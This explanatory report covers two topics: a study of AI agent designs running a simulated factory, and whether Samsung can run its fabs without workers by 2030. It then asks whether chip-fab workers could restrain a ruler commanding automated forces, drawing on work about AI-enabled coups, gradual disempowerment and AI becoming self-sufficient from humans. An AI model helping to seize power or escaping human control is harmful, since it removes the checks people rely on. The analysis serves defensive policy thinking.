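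The researchers compared three designs. In one, a single agent controlled the whole factory. In the peer-to-peer design, each station had its own agent, and the agents messaged each other. In the coordinator design, a central agent ran the conveyor and gave instructions to the station agents.

Each design attempted nine tasks ten times. Three of the tasks contained a fault that set off no alarm: one station held only defective blocks, an assembly station reported placing blocks without doing so, or a section of conveyor reported moving a plate that had not moved.

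| Successful runs | Single agent | Peer-to-peer | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six simpler tasks | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Defective blocks | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Assembly station placing nothing | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Conveyor not moving | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Total | 84 of 90 (93%) | 84 of 90 (93%) | 78 of 90 (87%) |

The agents had no instructions for handling the hidden faults. In all ten runs with the failed conveyor, the coordinator inferred that the clockwise route was blocked and sent the plate counterclockwise. The same design did worst with the defective blocks. In eight runs it kept sending the plate back and forth between assembly and inspection until time ran out, after about 17 minutes on average.

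The totals reached 93% largely because of the simpler tasks. On the three tasks with hidden faults, the single agent and the peer-to-peer design each succeeded in 80% of runs and the coordinator in 63%. However, all the agents used a version of Gemma 4 small enough to run on one workstation. Much stronger models exist, so these scores probably understate what AI can now do.

Software also helped the agents by giving them the location of every plate before each decision and hiding any action that was physically impossible at that moment. Without the location updates, the single agent's overall success rate fell from 93% to 88%.

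### From wooden blocks to wafers

In the simulated factory, sending a plate the other way round kept production running but did not repair the conveyor. Fabs similarly send wafers to another etcher while one is out of service, but this fails when too many tools are waiting for repair or the broken tool has no substitute. The simulated factory also relied on a human operator when a station ran out of blocks, since the agent had to request more and wait for the operator's confirmation.

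Mistakes were also easy to reverse. The inspection station returned its result within the same run, and another station could take a faulty plate apart so that assembly could start again. The agents could therefore find a fault by trial and error. A fab can sometimes redo a lithography pattern, but it cannot put back a film that an etcher has removed. A wrong guess may ruin a wafer, and the result may not be known for weeks. An agent that paused for 17 minutes might also let other wafers exceed their queue-time limits.

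The tasks were short too. The longest needed at least 41 actions, whereas a wafer goes through hundreds of steps or more. The simulated faults were also clear-cut, because the plate either moved or did not. An etcher usually gets worse gradually, and the damage may depend on what another tool did to the wafer days earlier.

*Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds similar problems across manufacturing. Most factories that use AI agents are at an early stage and often give them fixed workflows. Agents have trouble with long tasks in which each step depends on the physical result of earlier ones, and with equipment whose condition keeps changing. Agents' answers also vary, so an unchecked decision can damage a machine. Ren and colleagues rank agents on five levels, from assistants that look things up to systems that keep improving themselves. At the second level, agents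 still call a person when something unexpected happens. An unmanned fab would need at least the fourth level, at which they work autonomously across several processes.

One solution is to let agents plan but not act. Köhle and colleagues suggest that agents could write a production program and test it in simulation, and an engineer would then approve it for the real machines. Such a fab could have no workers on the floor and still depend on the engineer.

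### Whether 2030 is realistic

Whether a fab counts as "unmanned" depends on the definition. Under a loose definition, the industry reached the target long ago, because nobody touched a wafer in normal operation at the fab IBM opened in 2002. The strictest definition would rule out even a visiting repair crew. Samsung has not published a definition that specifies how many people could still enter the fab or how many engineers would work elsewhere.

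Keeping workers off the floor entirely would be hard in a hypothetical fab with 1,000 tools that each need some kind of hands-on work once a week.

| Share of the work that machines do unaided | Jobs left for people each week |
|---|---|
| 95% | 50 |
| 99% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1 |

At 95%, people would have to enter about seven times a day. At 99%, a small crew could come in once or twice a day, and the floor would be empty most of the time. Even at 99.9%, the fab would need someone who could do the remaining job, which would probably be one of the hardest.

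To run every fab without workers on the floor by the end of 2030, Samsung would have to get its robots from planned maintenance to unforeseen repairs in about four years. It would have to test them on each type of tool, including old ones designed for human hands, and introduce them across 12 production lines that it can't stop for long. Its suppliers would have to stop sending field service engineers onto the floor, or send robots instead. Software would also have to be reliable enough to decide when to scrap wafers or shut down a tool. Any of these steps could take longer than planned, and there is little public evidence of progress on the robots.

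The best argument that Samsung will succeed starts with how fast AI is improving. Models that can diagnose faults and write control software can also help engineers design and train robots, so past progress in robotics may be a poor guide to the next four years. A fab is also easier for a robot to work in than a home or a street, because the floor is flat, the lighting is constant, and the same few hundred types of job recur on machines whose makers can supply exact drawings. Samsung can practise repairs in a digital twin before trying them on a real tool.

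Samsung's focus on memory also helps, because memory fabs need less process tuning than foundry fabs. With its current profits, the company could pay for spare tools to take over when others fail, so that repairs could wait until a crew's next visit.

These advantages are greatest in a new memory fab with tools chosen for robots, and smallest in an old fab or one that makes many different chips. By 2030, Samsung could probably have at least one line with no workers on the floor for most of each day. It is much less likely to have cleared workers from all its lines, unless robots improve about as fast as language models have.

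Samsung could show how close it is to its 2030 target by publishing how often people enter a line, for how long and why. If visits fell steadily without a drop in output or yield, the target would become much more credible. A count of robots would be much less useful, since a fab could have hundreds of them and still need a technician every hour.

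## Whether fab workers could restrain a ruler with automated forces

Until robots can repair a fab's tools, a ruler whose soldiers and police are machines will still need people to make the chips inside them. Those people could refuse to work, but their refusal would probably come too late to stop a coup, and a modest stock of chips could keep an existing force going for years. A refusal would do more to slow the growth of the ruler's AI computing power. But nearly all the specialists would have to refuse together, and the ruler of their country could watch, pay and threaten them.

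### Soldiers who can refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their people partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and military service. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and army. If it does too much harm to the population those forces come from, the forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and officials can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints. The paper compares the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and so have less need to listen to their citizens.

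Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines deliberate seizures of power. Soldiers in established democracies rarely join coups, since they are loyal to their country's institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A leader who commanded obedient military robots would not need to persuade soldiers to join. The robots would not have to replace the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. Strikes against the new ruler might also fail, because AI could do the strikers' jobs.

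*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI would eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because threats of punishment don't deter it and it has no loyalty or sense of honour. Forethought considers the related danger that someone could secretly build military AI to obey a person other than the ruler. A ruler with these worries might keep some human soldiers, and then chip workers would not be the last people able to refuse to cooperate.

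None of these works argues that chip workers could be a check on power. Kulveit and colleagues don't discuss chipmaking. Forethought touches on it, recommending that several countries take part in the supply chain for AI computing and that AI companies be discouraged from designing their own chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) come closest in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. They expect chip production to be the last part of AI development to be automated, because it involves so many kinds of physical work and robotics has advanced slowly. They also expect AI progress that relies on better chips to spread power more widely than progress in software alone, but to the countries and owners in the chip supply chain rather than its workers.

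The argument extends to workers only if automated forces need a continuing supply of chips, that supply depends on many willing people, those people would refuse together, and the ruler could not replace them.

### A million machines from three days of wafers

The first premise is weak for weapons and surveillance devices that already exist. Suppose each device needs one chip with an area of 100 square millimetres. A standard estimate of the number of whole chips on a round wafer is

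N = πd² / (4A) − πd / √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of a chip. The second term removes the incomplete chips around the edge. A 300 mm wafer holds about 640 of these chips, and at a yield of 80%, 512 of them work. A million devices therefore need about 1,950 wafers. A fab with the capacity TSMC first planned for Arizona, 20,000 wafers a month, starts that many in three days, though they take about three months to finish.

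A coup would need far fewer devices. Ten thousand would take 20 wafers, which fit in a single transport box. Fab workers could hardly notice an order that small, let alone organise against it.

How long the force would then last depends on how quickly it loses machines.

| Use of the force | Chips needed each year | Fab time to make a year's supply |
|---|---|---|
| A million devices, 10% lost each year | 100,000 | About 7 hours |
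| A million single-use drones each month | 12 million | About 5 weeks |

In the first case, a ruler who had set aside another million chips could replace every loss for ten years. Without spares, the force would still take more than six years to shrink by half. Even in the second case, which resembles a major war, five weeks of chip production would replace a year's losses.

Real devices need more than one chip. If each needed ten of this size, a million devices would take about a month's production instead of three days. They also need many other kinds of chips, as the parts in captured Russian weapons show, along with batteries and motors. A ruler would have to stock all of these, and a shortage of any one could ground drones. Older designs may also become useless against an enemy that learns to jam or shoot them down, though this matters less for a force meant to control unarmed civilians.

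To prevent such a stockpile, workers would have to refuse to make the chips before the ruler had built it. At that point, the chips might look like any other order, and the ruler might not yet have done anything that most workers thought worth a strike.

### A halt in computing power

Running AI on a large scale and training better AI both take far more silicon than flying drones does. Davidson and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's sales that the world's stock of AI chips doubles about every 12 months. If a ruler and a rival started with equal computing power, and the ruler's chip supply stopped while the rival's stock kept doubling, the ruler's existing chips would keep working but would provide only half the rival's computing power after one year and an eighth after three.

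Better software would make up for part of the loss. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard falls by a factor of three each year. If a developer's stock of chips also doubles each year, it can do the equivalent of six times as much training after one year and 36 times as much after two. Without new chips, it can do three times as much after one year and nine times as much after two. A refusal would therefore slow the ruler's AI development considerably without stopping it. The slowdown could be larger, since researchers also need computing power to find better software.

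Fab workers' power to restrain a ruler could also be much smaller. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that, once AI does the research, software improvements alone could keep AI progress accelerating. If that happened, a ruler might get much stronger AI from the chips already in the data centre and use it to design robots that replace the fab workers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A long refusal by workers at the leading-edge fabs could interrupt it. The refusal would matter most if it came early, while AI still depended on new chips to improve.

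### How few people a ruler would need

The second premise is that chipmaking takes many willing people. Existing fabs employ thousands, but a ruler who made only a single old design and accepted low output could need fewer.

As a rough lower estimate, a small fab that kept one person from each of 30 specialities on duty at all times would need 126 people, since each post takes 4.2 people to cover. Even allowing for the complexity of modern tools, a crew of a few hundred seems possible for a simple product. A leading-edge fab would need many more. Both kinds of fab would also depend on the people who make their chemicals, gases and spare parts, most of whom would not know which chips they were helping to produce.

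The crew's skills would matter more than its size. Suppose 600 people work in the 30 specialities, 20 in each, and each person independently has a probability q of being willing to work for the ruler. The chance that the ruler finds at least one willing expert in every speciality is

P = (1 − (1 − q)²⁰)³⁰

| Share of workers willing | Chance of covering every speciality |
|---|---|
| 5% | Almost zero |
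| 10% | 2% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 98% |

One expert can't fill a post around the clock, but could train others to help. With these invented numbers, workers could stop the fab if nine in ten refused, but probably not if only seven in ten did. In practice, their choices would not be independent. A respected engineer might persuade a whole team to stay or leave, and if the team left, one speciality could be short of staff even if most of the fab kept working. The ruler could also move willing experts from one fab to another.

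### Refusing together

The third premise is the hardest to defend. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd can see what obeying would mean, and refusing has an immediate effect. A fab technician who clears an alarm is helping to make a chip that may end up in a weapon, a car or a washing machine months later, and one technician staying home has almost no effect.

Workers therefore have little reason to take the risk unless they expect most of their colleagues to do the same. Samsung's unions solved this problem with public rallies, announced strike dates and tens of thousands of members, but a ruler could ban the rallies, the announcements and the unions themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict unrest and stop it before it grows. A fab's staff would be particularly easy to watch because they number only a few thousand and their employer knows their names, shifts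 and addresses. Even in democratic South Korea, a court ordered Samsung's unions to keep doing the work that protects machines and wafers.

Many workers might also support the ruler because they share the ruler's politics, fear a foreign enemy more than their own government, or believe that the chips are for defence. The physicist Andrei Sakharov helped design Soviet hydrogen bombs because he thought they would keep the balance with the United States. After he published an essay in 1968 calling for intellectual freedom and disarmament, the authorities barred him from secret work and continued the weapons programme without him.

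Fab workers who didn't support the ruler might accept money. Paying 3,000 of them $1 million a year each would cost $3 billion, which a large state could easily afford. Kulveit and colleagues note that rentier states use their wealth to keep the loyalty of the elites and the military. Fab workers could join this group. They would have bargaining power, as Samsung's chip workers did, but they might use it for themselves rather than for everyone else.

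### Coercion and sabotage

A ruler could also force people to work, since skilled people can evidently do difficult technical work in captivity. The Soviet Union designed its first nuclear weapons in Arzamas-16, a fenced town that did not appear on public maps. Its scientists needed permission to leave, but they had better food and housing than most Soviet citizens. After the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev was arrested in 1937, he and other imprisoned engineers designed a successful bomber, the Tu-2, in a prison design office.

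These cases are an imperfect guide to a fab. Tupolev's team had to produce a design that others could test, whereas fab workers have to get hundreds of steps right every day. An unwilling technician could ignore a reading that looked slightly wrong or clean a chamber badly. As with TSMC's contaminated photoresist, the loss might not show up for weeks. The ruler would have to watch the workers with people or software that understood the process almost as well as they did.

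The effect of this sabotage would depend on the size of the chip. By the simple yield formula, a tenfold rise in fatal defects could cut the yield of a 1-square-centimetre chip from 90% to 37%. That would ruin a commercial fab, but a ruler who needed a million such chips could still make them from about six days' worth of wafers. The yield of an 8-square-centimetre AI processor would fall from 45% to 0.03%, or about one working chip in 3,000. Designers can add spare circuits that save some damaged processors, but the yields of large chips would still fall far more than those of small ones. Quiet resistance, like open refusal, would therefore limit the supply of AI processors more than the supply of drone chips.

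### Replacements at home and abroad

The fourth premise, that the ruler has no substitute for fab workers, may hold for a while, because newcomers need long training from people who already know the work. A ruler could import chips, as Russia does, or hire foreigners who already have the skills, as China did for its EUV project. Both options depend on people the ruler does not control.

Robots would be a more permanent substitute for fab workers. In Forethought's coup scenarios, AI can fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. AI that could do everything a soldier does could probably also learn to service an etcher, so fab workers would offer little protection in those scenarios. They would matter in a less extreme case, where machines can police a country but can't yet repair the tools that make their chips. This case is plausible because a drone can follow a crowd or fire a weapon without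 being able to fit an O-ring.

Nobody knows how long this period would last. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it plausible that AI will be able to survive and grow without people within 5 to 10 years. Cotra's article in Asterisk, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, describes such AI as having its own factories, mines and fabs, with robots to operate them. On that estimate, fab workers could lose their leverage between 2031 and 2036. A ruler willing to wait might treat them well until robots could replace them.

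Foreign suppliers are a separate and in some ways better check. A Dutch engineer who refuses to service a scanner does not live under the ruler's police, and an export ban can withdraw thousands of such engineers at once. No country currently makes leading-edge chips entirely with its own machines and materials. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore proposes distributing essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to keep any one of them from gaining too much power.

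A foreign boycott depends on governments rather than on workers' consciences. A supplier country might not join because it is the ruler's ally or fears losing the trade. The withdrawal of American engineers did not stop China's fabs, partly because other foreigners stayed. A ruler who already had a working fab could also keep making older chips until its machines broke down and the local staff could not repair them. A boycott, like a refusal by the workers, would most affect leading-edge chips.

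### When the government is legitimate

Fab workers who could stop a tyrant could also stop an elected government from defending its country. Nobody elects them, and they could use the same power to demand higher pay during a war or to block a policy that most voters support. A foreign enemy might need to recruit only a few of them to use that power itself.

A handful of workers could shut a fab briefly by contaminating a chemical or damaging a scanner, but it could reopen once their colleagues had repaired the damage. Keeping it closed for years would require nearly everyone in at least one vital speciality to refuse to work. A small group is therefore more dangerous to a legitimate government in an emergency than to a ruler who can wait for repairs.

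If three days' production can supply a million devices, a democracy can cheaply stockpile enough chips to protect its existing weapons against a strike or sabotage at the fabs. Anyone who later seized power would inherit the stockpile and the same protection. Lost production is harder to guard against in AI computing, where a year without new chips could leave a democracy with half the computing power of its rival.

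Governments could instead build checks into the weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can leave room for human disobedience. Forethought recommends training military AI to refuse illegal orders, dividing control of it among several officers and giving autonomous weapons a human-controlled off-switch. These measures would take effect when an order was given, whereas a strike at a fab might take years to have an effect. They would also leave the decision to restrain a ruler to laws and officials rather than to fab workers.

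Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards while seizing power. A ruler could change a drone's software with one update, but would still need fab technicians until robots could do their work. The ruler would have good reason to pay for those robots.
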